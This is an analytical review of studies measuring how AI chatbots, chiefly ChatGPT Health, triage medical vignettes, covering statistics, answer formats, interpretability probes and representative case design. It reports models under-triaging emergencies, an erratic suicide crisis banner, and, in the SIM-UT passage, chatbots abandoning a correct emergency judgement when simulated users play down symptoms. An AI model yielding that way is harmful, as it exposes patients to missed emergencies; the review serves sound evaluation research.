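ChatGPT Health under-triaged the asthma patient 88% of the time and the diabetic patient 16% of the time. The headline figure of 51.6% is the average of these two rates and is not close to either. It would have been very different if the test had included only one of the two scenarios.

After one of the journal's reviewers worried about the small number of emergencies, the team added four textbook ones on January 27: stroke, anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction), meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health chose D in all 128 answers about these cases. Across all six emergencies, it under-triaged in 33 of 192 answers, or 17%.

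Ramaswamy and colleagues think that it recognises classic presentations but fails when the danger lies in where the illness is heading. This fits the data, but so would a particular weakness with asthma. The new cases also undermine the "inverted U" that the team describes, in which accuracy is high at the middle levels and falls at both ends. With all six emergencies included, accuracy at level D is 83%, higher than at level C. (OpenAI may have updated the product between the two rounds of testing, as Ramaswamy and colleagues acknowledge.)

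### Why 64 answers are not 64 cases

The 16 variants of a vignette describe the same illness with the same symptoms. If ChatGPT Health misjudges the asthma case when the patient is described as a white man, it will probably also misjudge it when the patient is described as a Black woman, so the second answer adds little. The reviewer wrote that the study had not truly tested the model 960 times if the variations did not affect the output.

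One can estimate how much information the answers contain. Let n be the number of answers, m the number per vignette and ρ the correlation between answers to the same vignette. The effective number of independent answers is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The under-triage rates for the four vignettes were 81%, 94%, 31% and 0%, which give an intraclass correlation (ρ) of about 0.62. The 64 answers therefore carry as much information as 64 / (1 + 15 × 0.62), or about six, independent answers. The 95% confidence interval around 51.6% runs from about 12% to 91%, compared with roughly 39% to 64% if all 64 answers were independent. Even the wider interval is too narrow, because it treats the two versions of each illness as unrelated.

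More variants of the asthma vignette would show more precisely how ChatGPT Health responds to this patient, but they would do little to support a claim about emergencies in general. That would require vignettes about other emergencies.

In the released data, Fraile Navarro and colleagues looked up ChatGPT Health's answers to the variants with no companion's remark, no barrier to care and a male patient of unstated race. ChatGPT Health had under-triaged one of the four, the asthma vignette with objective data. It got the other asthma vignette right in this form and wrong in all 15 others. The added details may have made its answers worse, or the difference could be luck.

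### What the model was told about the asthma patient

The asthma patient is 36 and has been wheezing for 12 hours, with only brief relief from four uses of a rescue inhaler. The patient can speak in full sentences and, in the version with objective data, is not using accessory muscles, the extra neck and chest muscles people use when they struggle to breathe. ChatGPT Health repeatedly gave these two facts as reasons the patient could wait.

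Both are observed cues that were already written into the vignette, and few people typing at home would think to mention their neck muscles. Some of the false reassurance in this case came from the vignette's clinical wording.

D was also less clearly the only right answer than the headline suggests. *Clinical Guidelines Evidence for Vignette Gold Standards*, a file that Ramaswamy and colleagues released with the paper, bases the label on the failed inhaler treatment. It cites an American action plan under which a patient whose inhaler has not helped should call a doctor at once, and go to hospital if they are no better after 15 minutes and have not reached a doctor. The file also counts the 12-hour illness as meeting a criterion that requires 24 hours.

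The four-level scale has no option for a doctor who wants this patient seen within hours, but not necessarily in an emergency room. A patient who follows answer C could wait two days, which is too long for someone whose inhaler is failing. The physician who audited answers for Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not think D was the only defensible level. That is one doctor's opinion against three, but the emergency rate falls to 16% without the asthma scenario.

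Ramaswamy and colleagues also contradict themselves about how ill the patient was. They describe "impending respiratory failure" in the abstract and base this partly on a raised carbon dioxide level of 46 mmHg in the supplement. But they write in the guideline file that 46 is normal for blood from a vein and has no prognostic significance of its own. Mount Sinai stressed in its press release that ChatGPT Health identified early signs of respiratory failure and still advised waiting. If the value was normal, the model misinterpreted it as a warning sign, which is a different error from recognizing a danger and disregarding it.

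The ketoacidosis label is sounder, although the notes conflict here too. The supplement describes the blood results as meeting the diagnostic criteria, while the guideline file places them at the boundary, with ketones of 2.8 against a threshold of 3.0. But ketoacidosis usually develops in less than 24 hours, so a patient this close to it cannot safely wait for an appointment the day after tomorrow, and the five answers that told him he could were wrong.

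### A relative who plays down the symptoms

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested eight hypotheses about the four changes to the vignettes, and only one test gave a significant result. For that one, they counted how often ChatGPT Health's answer in edge cases differed from its answer to the unmodified vignette. It differed in 8 of 240 answers (3.3%) when nobody had commented on the symptoms, and in 32 of 240 (13.3%) when a relative or friend had played them down.

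This is the source of the odds ratio of 11.7 in the abstract, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.7 to 36.6. It does not mean that a shift was 12 times as likely. The shifts were four times as frequent, and the simple odds ratio is

(32 / 208) / (8 / 232) ≈ 4.5

The larger figure comes from a statistical model that compares answers within the same vignette. This kind of model gives a higher ratio when a few vignettes account for many of the shifts.

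According to the abstract, most of the shifts were toward less urgent care, but the count was 21 of 40. The other 19 were toward more urgent care, though a few of these may have come from variants without the remark. ChatGPT Health chose a level below the accepted range in only 3 of the 480 answers on edge cases.

A companion's remark therefore made the answers less stable, but almost never made them unsafe by the study's standard. Among clear cases at levels C and D, under-triage was slightly less common with the remark (13.4%) than without it (17.9%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some change in the answers to borderline cases may even be reasonable, because what real companions say carries some information about how ill a patient is.

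The study found no significant effect of race, gender or barriers to care. Under-triage was 17.0% for Black patients and 14.3% for the others, and the confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.51 to 7.53. As Ramaswamy and colleagues told the reviewers, this doesn't rule out a difference that would matter to patients.

### The crisis banner

ChatGPT Health is also supposed to show a banner with a crisis line when a user may be suicidal. In one vignette, the banner appeared in all 16 variants without objective data and in none of the 16 that added normal laboratory results. The team then tested seven such scenarios with and without objective data, and the banner appeared in only 41 of 224 answers.

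This is a serious failure, whatever one thinks of the triage results. The press release also describes the alerts as inverted relative to risk, which the data support less well. The banner appeared in 17% of answers when the patient had thought of a method and in 24% when the patient had active suicidal thoughts but no method. Each of these groups had three scenarios, and only one of the three produced any banners. The banner appeared least often, in 6% of answers, for the single scenario with passive thoughts. ChatGPT Health showed the banner erratically, but seven scenarios are too few to establish that it appeared less often as risk increased.

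Laboratory results had no consistent effect either. In another scenario, the banner appeared in all 16 answers when the results were included and in only seven when they were left out. Adding medically irrelevant detail can evidently change what this system does, and the direction of the change is hard to predict.

### Is 52% a lower bound?

Another reviewer objected that people who use ChatGPT Health will write long, unstructured messages, and that nobody had checked whether the vignettes resembled them. Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that their tidy vignettes probably made the task easier, but that the direction and size of any difference needed to be tested directly. They were more confident in the revised manuscript, where they wrote that their error rates "likely constitute a lower bound", since a system that fails with clean information is unlikely to do better with incomplete information.

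This sounds like common sense, but it requires messier input to do harm and follow-up questions to add nothing, or at least to help less than the mess hurts. Let E be the under-triage rate on the vignettes, h the increase caused by messier input, and g the share of the resulting errors that a conversation would put right. For the same patients, the real rate is at least E only if

(E + h)(1 − g) ≥ E, which means g ≤ h / (E + h)

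With E at 0.52 and an invented h of 0.15, questions would need to correct no more than about 22% of the errors. If messier input did no harm at all, correcting any errors would break the bound. (The formula ignores the errors that a conversation might introduce.)

The study contains some evidence about h, because half the vignettes lack objective data. Accuracy on clear cases was 55% without the data and 78% with it, mostly because over-triage was more common without it. Under-triage of emergencies was lower without the data, at 47% against 56%, and for ketoacidosis it fell from five answers in 16 to none. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that normal values may have led ChatGPT Health to underestimate the urgency. Its explanations fit this, since it described the diabetic patient's potassium and creatinine as fine.

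Five answers about one patient are weak evidence, and the overall difference for emergencies could easily be due to chance. But these results don't support the assumption that less information leads to more missed emergencies.

The shorter vignettes leave out measurements but are still organised, accurate and complete about symptoms. A real user might also forget to mention the diabetes, or write "used my inhaler a bit" after using it four times. None of the 960 prompts tested omissions or understatements like these, which could plausibly do a lot of harm. Healthcare Brew mentions an earlier British study, of a different design, in which general-purpose chatbots triaged users incorrectly most of the time.

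The study can't provide any evidence about g, because the prompt did not allow ChatGPT Health to ask questions. OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew that the design "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold" and gives a misleading picture of real performance. The first part is fair, since a chatbot that asked the asthma patient whether the inhaler was still working might well change its advice. But her statement includes no figures showing that ChatGPT Health asks such questions or uses the answers well. OpenAI's own test of health advice, HealthBench, also relies on synthetic conversations, as Ramaswamy and colleagues point out.

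The lower bound also has a problem that has nothing to do with how people write. It assumes that real emergencies are as hard for ChatGPT Health as the two in the headline. Suppose a share w of real emergencies resemble those two and the rest resemble the four textbook ones. Even with perfectly tidy messages, the expected rate of under-triage is

0.516 × w + 0 × (1 − w)

which is 26% if w is one half. The 52% can therefore be a lower bound only if w is close to 1, or if messy input does enough harm to make up the difference.

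The same reviewer pointed out that people in a true emergency are more likely to call an ambulance than to consult a chatbot, which helps the paper's case. This is probably truest of textbook emergencies. Someone whose face has suddenly drooped may never open ChatGPT, while someone who has been wheezing since last night might ask it whether they can wait until morning. The emergencies that reach the chatbot would then be mostly less obvious ones, and w could be high. The journal's editors asked for data on how people use ChatGPT Health, but Ramaswamy and colleagues had none from which to estimate w.

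## The same vignettes in other formats

One of the journal's reviewers suggested letting ChatGPT Health answer in its own words and sorting the answers into the four levels afterwards. Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that they had used a single template, with and without space for measurements, and had tried no other wording. They defended the fixed options by saying that a letter can be scored without interpretation, but conceded that the options might change how much a model hedges.

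A team in Sydney has since made the comparison twice on other models. In the first study, models triaged better without the exam-style instructions. In the second, which used the original vignettes, models answering freely did slightly worse overall and under-triaged far more emergencies.

### Seventeen new scenarios

Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026), in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, tested five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 17 scenarios of their own, including an asthma attack and ketoacidosis. They presented each scenario as a structured case, as a message in lay language and as a shorter message like one typed in a hurry.

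The models received all three forms with exam-style instructions based on those in the ChatGPT Health test, and also received the two lay forms without instructions. Two of the five models tested then read the free-text answers and assigned each one a triage level.

| Form of the message | With exam instructions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Structured case | 68.0% | – |
| Lay language | 66.1% | 72.0% |
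| Short lay message | 61.2% | 68.1% |

Among lay messages, accuracy was 6.4 percentage points higher without the exam instructions. The difference varied a lot by model, from a gain of 14.7 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to a loss of 0.6 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Because this comparison used only lay messages, it doesn't measure the gap between an exam and a chat. The structured case with exam instructions, which is closest to the ChatGPT Health test, scored only about two points below the free chat.

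Patients did not write the "patient-style" messages. According to the first version of the paper, two of the researchers wrote them independently and then reconciled the differences. In the latest version, the team explains that language models generated the scenarios and messages under a physician's direction.

### One asthma patient, 25 times

The most striking result came from the structured asthma case. The team gave it to each model 25 times with the four letters and 25 times with a request for free text. The table shows how often the models recommended going to the emergency room.

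| Model | Four letters | Free text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

Adding one of the other instructions (the ban on questions, the 150-word limit or the rule about using only the message) never had a comparable effect. In the first version, Fraile Navarro and colleagues concluded that forced choice, in which the model must pick one of a few fixed options, was the main cause of the failures.

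The p-values for the three affected models are all below 10⁻⁷, so chance is not a plausible explanation. But, as with the original study's 16 variants, repeated answers about one patient can't be used to estimate how often the format would matter for other patients.

The team's other results suggest that the effect depends heavily on how the case is described. With the four letters, the models sent the asthma patient to the emergency room in 10 of 25 trials with the structured case, 12 of 25 with the lay message and all 25 with the shortest message. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in all five of its trials with the structured case, none with the lay message and all five with the shortest message. The shortest message may have produced the safest answers because it left out reassuring details like those ChatGPT Health cited when it told its own asthma patient to wait. Even in free text, Gemini 3.1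 Pro chose the emergency room in only two of five answers to the lay message.

The pattern reversed when the team used the original study's own prompts. GPT-5.2, which had mostly failed on the team's asthma case under forced choice, got all 16 variants of the original symptom-only asthma vignette right. Claude Opus 4.6, which had been perfect, got 7 of 16. On the symptom-only ketoacidosis vignette it got 9 of 16, including all eight variants without a companion's remark but only one of the eight in which a relative or friend played down the symptoms.

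Finally, the team took one variant of each vignette and gradually removed the exam instructions. If forced choice were hiding good judgement, the answers should have become more urgent. For asthma, two of the five models chose the emergency room on the full prompt, but neither judge found that recommendation in any of the ten answers to the barest prompt. The supplementary tables in the paper's first version therefore already contained the evidence against a general claim about forced choice.

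### Sixty vignettes in four formats

In the second study, Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested six models on the 60 released vignettes, varying the wording and the answer format separately. A language model rewrote each vignette as a patient might put it, keeping the facts. The diabetic man writes that he has "been peeing a lot" and asks whether this can wait, but he still reports his blood pH.

A clinician checked the 60 rewrites and found the facts right in 54, minor problems in five and a major problem in one. Eight of the 60 did not convey the same urgency as the original. After the review, the team replaced eight rewrites, including the ketoacidosis case with laboratory results. Evidently, a rewrite can keep the facts and still change the urgency, even when the writer is trying to preserve it.

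| Wording | Answer | Accuracy, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured | Letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Structured | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient-style | Letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |
| Patient-style | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |

The four emergency vignettes are the asthma and ketoacidosis cases that the original headline was based on, each with and without measurements. Models under-triaged these more than twice as often in free text, regardless of the wording they were given.

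Overall accuracy fell much less, because these are only 4 of the 60 vignettes. With structured wording, under-triage on these four rose by 18.7 points, which lowers overall accuracy by about 1.2 points (18.7 × 4/60). That is the whole drop, so free text made no net difference on the other 56 vignettes. With patient-style wording, the same calculation accounts for about 2 of the 5.7 points lost, so free text must also have lowered scores on other vignettes.

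The worst cell, at 50.0%, is almost identical to the 51.6% in the original study, but this is a coincidence and shows why similar figures should be compared with caution. The original figure came from one product answering structured prompts with a letter, and these six models had an under-triage rate of only 16.7% in that format.

The design is also less tidy than the table suggests, because moving from letter to free text removes several instructions in the first pair of rows and just one in the second. The structured prompt with letters includes instructions to give an explanation, a letter and a confidence rating, and to rely only on the message. The patient-style prompt with letters has an instruction to reply with a single letter and nothing else.

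### Why the two studies disagree

The most likely reason is that the two studies used different cases. The first study's largest effect came from one asthma text the team had produced itself, and GPT-5.2 already behaved differently on the original asthma text. The second study replaced the 17 scenarios with 60 vignettes, and for half of them either of two triage levels counts as correct.

The answer keys also ran in opposite directions. The emergency room was A in the 17 scenarios and D in the released prompts. Lettering has mattered a lot for at least one small model.

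Fraile Navarro and colleagues revised their claim accordingly. They first argued that the exam format systematically underestimates what models can do. The title of the latest version says that format, "not only model capability", shapes measured failure. This claim is weaker but much better supported. A different format can raise or lower the measured failure rate, and nobody can tell which from the format alone.

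Some changes in format have little effect on the results. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) compared two prompts on 112 psychiatric vignettes. One prompt defined four triage levels and asked for a letter, while the other left out the levels and asked for a one-sentence recommendation that included timing. Accuracy was 53.2% with letters and 58.9% with sentences. The chatbots recognised 94.4% of emergencies with letters and 96.2% with sentences.

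Psychiatric cases may differ from asthma and ketoacidosis. Asking for one sentence that includes a time also leaves little room for hedging, so it resembles forced choice more than an ordinary chat does. "Free text" covers both a one-sentence answer and a page of advice with five warnings, and the two may score quite differently.

### Advice with an "if" in it

To score a free-text answer, someone has to assign it to one of the four levels. Suppose the man with type 1 diabetes describes only his symptoms, and a model tells him to be seen today and to go to the emergency room if his glucose is high. "Today" falls between the scale's two most urgent levels. A judge who scores the main recommendation will choose the less urgent level, and the answer will count as under-triage.

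But the man probably owns a glucose meter. If he uses it, he will see a reading of about 320 mg/dL and go to the emergency room, as the answer key requires. Although the model gave him a rule instead of a triage level, following the rule leads this patient to the correct one.

In the second study, about 60% of the free-text answers were conditional and 37% asked the user a question. The four-level scale has no category for either kind of answer.

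How much this matters depends on what people do with the advice. Let U be the measured under-triage rate, c the share of under-triaged answers with a condition that the patient already meets, and q the chance that the patient checks the condition and acts on it. The share of patients who would stay away from the emergency room is then

U × (1 − c × q)

If U is 0.50, and we use invented values of 0.6 for c and 0.7 for q, the result is 0.29 instead of 0.50. Vignette tests cannot measure q.

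However, conditional advice should not always get full credit. One of ChatGPT Health's under-triaged answers told the diabetic patient to seek emergency care sooner if he developed persistent vomiting. He was not vomiting, so following that advice would have kept him at home with ketoacidosis. A fair scoring scheme would have to check whether the patient in the vignette already meets the stated condition, and whether he could find that out.

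Judges also disagree about what an answer recommends. In the psychiatric study, two clinically trained coders agreed with each other on 82.6% of recommendations and with the language model that scored the answers on 81.6%. The model was about as reliable as a person, but the coders disagreed on nearly one recommendation in five, even though each was only a sentence long.

In an extension of the second study, Fraile Navarro and colleagues put a longer instruction before the patient-style messages that asked the model to act as an experienced clinician and separate how serious a problem is from how soon it needs attention. With this instruction, accuracy ranged from 66.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 90.0% for GPT-5.3 Instant. An earlier version of their scoring software had misread answers that contained formatting such as bold type, which made some models appear to over-triage when they had not.

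The rise in under-triage from 20.8% to 50.0% could therefore mean that models gave worse advice in free text, that the judges scored similar advice more harshly, or both. The study's design cannot distinguish between these explanations. Some answers were also counted as errors because of the answer key for the asthma patient, which the team's clinician had questioned.

A further test would take fairly little work, because the structured prompt already makes each model write an explanation before its letter. Judges could score those explanations with the letters hidden. If they chose less urgent levels than the models had, the scoring would be at least partly responsible for the difference between formats. Researchers could also ask each model which of the four levels its free-text answer meant.

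Neither study tested ChatGPT Health, which was not available in the team's region when the work began. The researchers used three companies' underlying models directly, whereas a consumer product adds its own instructions and safety features. Their results show that the format can greatly change a rate like 52%, but not what the rate would have been for ChatGPT Health in free text.

### The same label with fewer facts

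In the original study, each scenario kept the same label with and without measurements, even though removing the measurements changes what a sensible reader should conclude.

The diabetic man's ketones and pH point to ketoacidosis, so he should go to hospital. Without those results, he is a man with type 1 diabetes who is thirsty, a little sick and passing a lot of urine. Some people who send that message have ketoacidosis, and others have high blood sugar that they can correct at home. The best first reply is probably to ask for his glucose and ketones, or to tell him what to do for each possible result. The text now fits several patients, although the label is still based on the one the author had in mind.

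The same mismatch also causes caution to be scored as an error in the least urgent cases. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that ChatGPT Health, when given no measurements, over-triaged nearly every patient who could have stayed at home. One of these patients has blood in the urine after exercise. If staying at home is safe because the test results are normal, a reader who hasn't seen them has good reason to suggest seeing a doctor.

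This also makes the first Sydney study harder to interpret. Accuracy under exam instructions fell from 68.0% to 61.2% as the messages became shorter, while the labels stayed the same. The models may have handled brief messages poorly, or the labels may have fitted those messages less well.

The effect on emergencies differs by product. Weilnhammer and colleagues cite results on the same 60 vignettes for OpenEvidence, an AI tool aimed mainly at clinicians. It under-triaged 25% of emergencies when given only symptoms and none when the measurements were included. ChatGPT Health under-triaged slightly more emergencies with the measurements than without them. Leaving out measurements can evidently make a model miss an emergency or keep falsely reassuring measurements from misleading it, but two illnesses are too few to show which is more common.

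### Inside three smaller models

If a model gives different answers to the same case, it might understand the case differently, or understand it the same way and choose a different answer. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026) investigated these two possibilities in two sizes of Google's Gemma 3 and in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. Anyone can download these models and record their internal activity, which is not possible with the larger commercial ones.

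On the 60 patient-style vignettes, free text raised the smaller Gemma model's accuracy from 55.0% to 71.7% but lowered the larger one's from 81.7% to 71.7%. Qwen's accuracy fell by 6.7 points, which could be chance.

The smaller Gemma got 14 vignettes right in free text but wrong when it had to choose a letter. In all 14, it chose an appointment within weeks when the label was 24 to 48 hours. The researchers then tried all 23 other ways of assigning the letters to the four options, and average accuracy rose to 69.8%, nearly as high as in free text. Most of the apparent triage failure therefore came from which letter was assigned to which option. Changing the letters made little difference to the other two models.

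The team trained a simple classifier to tell from a model's internal activity whether a vignette's accepted levels included the emergency room. It was almost perfect in both formats while the models were processing the patient's message, with areas under the curve between 0.95 and 1.00. At the last position before the answer, the area fell to about 0.87 for the smaller Gemma, 0.84 for the larger one and 0.53 for Qwen, which is close to guessing. Just before the model chose a letter, features of the activity that respond to medical content were inactive, and features that respond most to the answer instructions dominated.

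Fraile Navarro and colleagues conclude that the format effect probably arises when the model selects an answer, not when it processes the case. This is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than the numbers make it look. The patient's message comes before the answer instructions, and these models process text from left to right, so their activity during the message must be nearly the same in both formats. The team acknowledges this and ran checks for it.

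The loss of information about urgency just before the answer was also about as large in free text as with letters, so it can't by itself explain why answers differ between the two formats. When the researchers altered the format-linked features in the smaller Gemma, at most two of its 60 answers changed. They have found activity that accompanies the format effect but have not yet found its cause.

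To check the scoring problem, the same paper had the judges score the free-text answers again with a fifth option for answers that did not commit to a level. The larger Gemma gave four such answers, including one that made the level of care depend on the patient's blood pressure, and a clinician found three of them appropriate. The judges had already counted all four answers as correct under the original four levels, so hedging did not explain why this model did worse in free text. That may not hold for the larger commercial models, which gave conditional answers far more often.

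### Patients who answer from a script

None of these formats lets a model ask a question and use the reply. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) comes closer. It uses 500 cases, rebuilt from medical dialogues and consultations, in which the patient reveals the facts in up to three stages and the model has to respond after each one. Asking for more information counts as a correct response when the facts so far aren't enough to determine the level of care, such as when a user writes only "I feel dizzy. What should I do?"

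When more information was needed, eleven models asked for it only 19.0% of the time with no instructions and 33.5% of the time when told to be brief, safe and action-oriented. Their most common mistake was to recommend a non-urgent appointment straight away.

The short instruction also changed the kind of error GPT-5.5 made. The model failed to recommend urgent care in 15.7% of urgent cases without the instruction and 9.8% with it. But its rate of recommending professional care unnecessarily, or before it had enough information, rose from 43.1% to 56.9% of the cases where that error was possible. Someone choosing between the two prompts would have to decide how many unnecessary appointments are acceptable to avoid one missed emergency.

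With the instruction, average accuracy was 73.9% at the last stage, when the model had every fact, and 58.4% across all stages. The models got every stage of a case right only 34.9% of the time. A conventional vignette resembles the last stage, so it would miss most of the trouble. (The last stages also have a different mix of correct answers, which may account for part of the difference.)

The patient's next message is the same whatever the model says, so a model that asks a good question gets credit for it but no extra information. GPT-5.5 was one of the models tested, and it also helped build the cases and scored the answers. Two human reviewers checked 120 of its scores; one agreed with 95% of them and the other with 85%. The stricter reviewer disagreed mostly about answers that were cut off by the length limit or opened with a question.

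*LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) tested six models on growing portions of a conversation between a nurse and a patient, asking for an acuity level at five points. The models tended to stay with the level suggested by the first complaint, and their triage did not improve when they were given more of the conversation.

Models can also give up a correct answer during a conversation. In *SIM-UT* (2026), chatbots at first recognised emergencies such as reduced movements of an unborn baby or suspected meningitis in a child, but abandoned that judgement when simulated users played down the symptoms without adding new facts. A model that answers a vignette correctly could therefore still give unsafe advice in a conversation like this.

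Conversation can therefore introduce errors as well as correct them, and the only figures for its net effect are for diagnosis rather than triage. In *MedRoundsQA* (2026), models were 13 to 39 percentage points less accurate when they had to question a patient over as many as 20 turns than when they received the complete record. Covering more topics did not reliably improve accuracy. One model covered 37% of the expected topics and was 36% accurate, while another covered 14% and was 42% accurate.

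A model that fails such a test may have asked the wrong questions or misjudged the answers. *ELICITED* (2026) tests these skills separately. In the first experiment, each model questions the same simulated patient, and a separate, fixed reader assesses the ESI level from the information the model obtains. In the second, every model gets the same finished conversation and assigns the level itself. For the man with diabetes, the first experiment would show whether a model asks for his glucose, and the second would show whether it interprets a reading of 320 correctly.

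## Vignettes drawn from real cases

Even a test that assesses a model's questions separately from its interpretation of the answers can use patients unlike those the model will be used for, because whoever writes the cases decides which complaints appear, how often they are urgent and which details occur together. Several teams have tried to avoid making these choices themselves by building vignettes from descriptions that patients or staff had already recorded for other reasons.

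### Cues and the true state

The idea comes from Egon Brunswik, a psychologist who thought researchers should sample the situations in an experiment as well as the people. He called this representative design. It means drawing cases at random from the environment of interest, or creating cases that preserve its properties, as Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage (2004) explain in *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition*. Hoffrage and Hertwig describe a 1944 study in which someone interrupted a psychology student during her daily activities, indoors and outdoors, and asked about what she could see at that moment. The usual alternative is systematic design, in which the researcher varies each feature independently of the others.

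Brunswik's lens model explains why the difference matters. On one side of the lens is a true state that nobody can observe directly, such as how urgently a patient needs care. On the other side is someone's judgement of it. Between them are cues, each only loosely connected with the true state. *The Reality of “Real-Life” Neuroscience* explains the model's three main correlations with the example of guessing a person's age:

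- **Ecological validity** is the correlation between a cue and the true state.
- **Cue utilisation** is the correlation between a cue and the judgement.
- **Achievement** is the correlation between the judgement and the true state.

A good judge relies most on the cues with the highest ecological validity, meaning those that correlate most strongly in real settings with what is being judged. A test that changes those correlations penalises the judge for habits that work well with real patients.

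Suppose that half of 100 real patients with chest pain need urgent care, and that most of the urgent ones are older. A test designer keeps the same number of urgent cases but makes half of the patients in each group older, so that age has no connection with urgency. One judge calls every older patient urgent. Another ignores age and asks whether the pain comes on with effort, which gives the right answer for 70% of patients in every group. (All the numbers are invented.)

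| | Real patients | Designed test |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent, older | 40 | 25 |
| Urgent, younger | 10 | 25 |
| Not urgent, older | 10 | 25 |
| Not urgent, younger | 40 | 25 |
| Correct when judging by age | 80% | 50% |
| Correct when judging by effort | 70% | 70% |

The correlation between age and urgency is 0.6 among the real patients and 0 in the test. The test therefore ranks the two judges in the wrong order, even though it has the same share of urgent cases as the real patient group.

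Systematic design is still better for some questions. The ChatGPT Health study added a relative's remark to half the variants of every vignette, which makes it possible to test whether the remark itself changes the answer. In real cases, relatives might play down mild illnesses more often than serious ones, and the effect of the remark would be hard to separate from the effect of severity. But an average over the designed variants doesn't estimate how often the chatbot would be right with its users.

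### Forty-five posts from Reddit

Most tests of symptom checkers, the apps and websites that ask about symptoms and suggest what to do, have followed *Evaluation of symptom checkers for self diagnosis and triage* (Semigran, Linder and colleagues, 2015). That study used 45 vignettes from medical textbooks and similar sources, with 15 emergencies, 15 cases for a doctor's appointment and 15 for self-care. The symptom checkers gave appropriate triage advice in 57% of cases. One vignette describes a man with a swollen eyelid who has "localized tenderness to palpation and erythema", which is how a doctor would record an examination. A man at home would probably write that his eyelid is red and hurts when he touches it.

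Kopka, Napierala and colleagues (2024), in *The RepVig framework for designing use-case specific representative vignettes*, replaced these cases with real requests for help. Their method has six steps:

1. **Choose the situation.** They chose self-triage, in which a person with new symptoms decides whether and where to seek care.
2. **Collect descriptions.** They downloaded two weeks of posts from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where doctors answer medical questions. Of 8,794 posts, 5,388 remained after they removed duplicates and anything over 1,000 characters.
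3. **Set quotas.** They used data on what people enter into a symptom checker to decide how many vignettes each kind of complaint should have. Musculoskeletal pain got five, for example, and chest pain one.
4. **Draw and screen.** They drew posts at random and read 526. They rejected 423 as unsuitable and 58 because the quota was full, which left 45.
5. **Keep the wording.** They corrected typing errors and added metric units but changed nothing else.
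6. **Set the reference standard.** Two doctors independently rated each post as emergency, non-emergency or self-care, then discussed their disagreements.

The posts were drawn at random, but screening made the set less representative. Kopka and colleagues rejected posts that gave too little detail, such as a single sentence about foot pain, although a chatbot has to deal with messages like that. They also rejected posts about another person's symptoms unless the patient was an infant, so the set contains almost no companion reports. The two doctors saw only the posts, and nobody knows what was actually wrong with the patients.

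### What happened to the scores

Kopka and colleagues gave the new vignettes to 198 American laypeople, 12 symptom checkers and five language models. They compared the results with scores on Semigran's vignettes, taking the scores for laypeople and symptom checkers from earlier studies.

| Share correct | Laypeople, old → new | Symptom checkers, old → new | Language models, old → new |
|---|---|---|---|
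| All cases | 60.9% → 62.4% | 48.9% → 67.8% | 57.8% → 67.6% |
| Emergency | 67.5% → 78.6% | 54.4% → 75.0% | 66.7% → 50.0% |
| Non-emergency | 68.4% → 73.2% | 60.6% → 76.4% | 88.0% → 95.3% |
| Self-care | 46.7% → 34.6% | 31.7% → 46.8% | 18.7% → 6.2% |

The abstract reports higher accuracy in all three groups, but the small difference for laypeople could be due to chance (p = 0.16). The result for language models looks odd because they improved by ten points overall despite doing worse on emergencies and self-care.

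Case mix explains it. The percentages imply that the new set has 2 emergencies, 30 non-emergency cases and 13 self-care cases, where Semigran's had 15 of each. If pₖ is the share of cases at level k and Aₖ is the accuracy at that level, overall accuracy is

A = Σₖ pₖ Aₖ

Putting the language models' old accuracy rates into the new mix gives

(2 × 66.7 + 30 × 88.0 + 13 × 18.7) / 45 ≈ 67.0%

which is almost exactly the 67.6% they scored. The same calculation gives laypeople 62.1%, again close to their actual score. For both groups, the new mix accounts for nearly all of the change in overall accuracy, and the differences at each level more or less cancel out.

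The models often recommended a doctor's appointment, which raised their accuracy. A program that gave everyone this advice would be right for 33% of Semigran's cases and 67% of the new ones, and the models hardly did better. Overall accuracy on a realistic mix can therefore be a very poor measure of skill, as it was for the children in Chengdu, nearly all of whom were at the least urgent level.

For symptom checkers, however, the new mix would raise the old score only to 52.0%, which leaves almost 16 points unexplained. They may cope better with the kinds of problems people post online. But the older scores date from 2020 and cover more products, and Kopka and colleagues counted a new answer as correct if either of two people entering the case obtained it. The ranking of the products also changed. Drugs.com fell from first place to seventh and NHS 111 rose from eighth to a tie for first,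 so someone choosing a product for the public would have made a different choice with each set.

The emergency figures deserve little weight because they come from two posts. The language models' scores are also out of date, since the five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, date from 2023. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a November 2026 comparison on respiratory questions, ChatGPT-5.5 chose the exact reference level in 77% of its answers and Grok 4.1 in 63%. The cases and levels differ from those in the Reddit set, so the figures do not measure progress since 2023.

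### Weighted vignettes from a German helpline

Forty-five posts can't cover the variety of problems that people bring to a triage service. *Generating Population-Linked Case Vignettes From Nationwide Triage Data* (Seidel, Steiger and colleagues, 2026) started from 3.2 million assessments that Germany's medical on-call service, 116117, made in one year. Patients phoned, filled in an online form or came to a contact point in person. Each assessment used the same family of triage software, which presented a series of questions and recommended how soon and where the patient should be treated.

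Seidel and colleagues drew 50,000 assessments at random. They used a language model trained on German text to turn each set of questions and answers into a list of numbers, so that similar cases had similar numbers, and grouped the cases into 593 clusters. They kept the 498 clusters with at least 30 cases and 16 smaller ones that contained only emergencies. These 514 clusters covered 96.8% of the sample.

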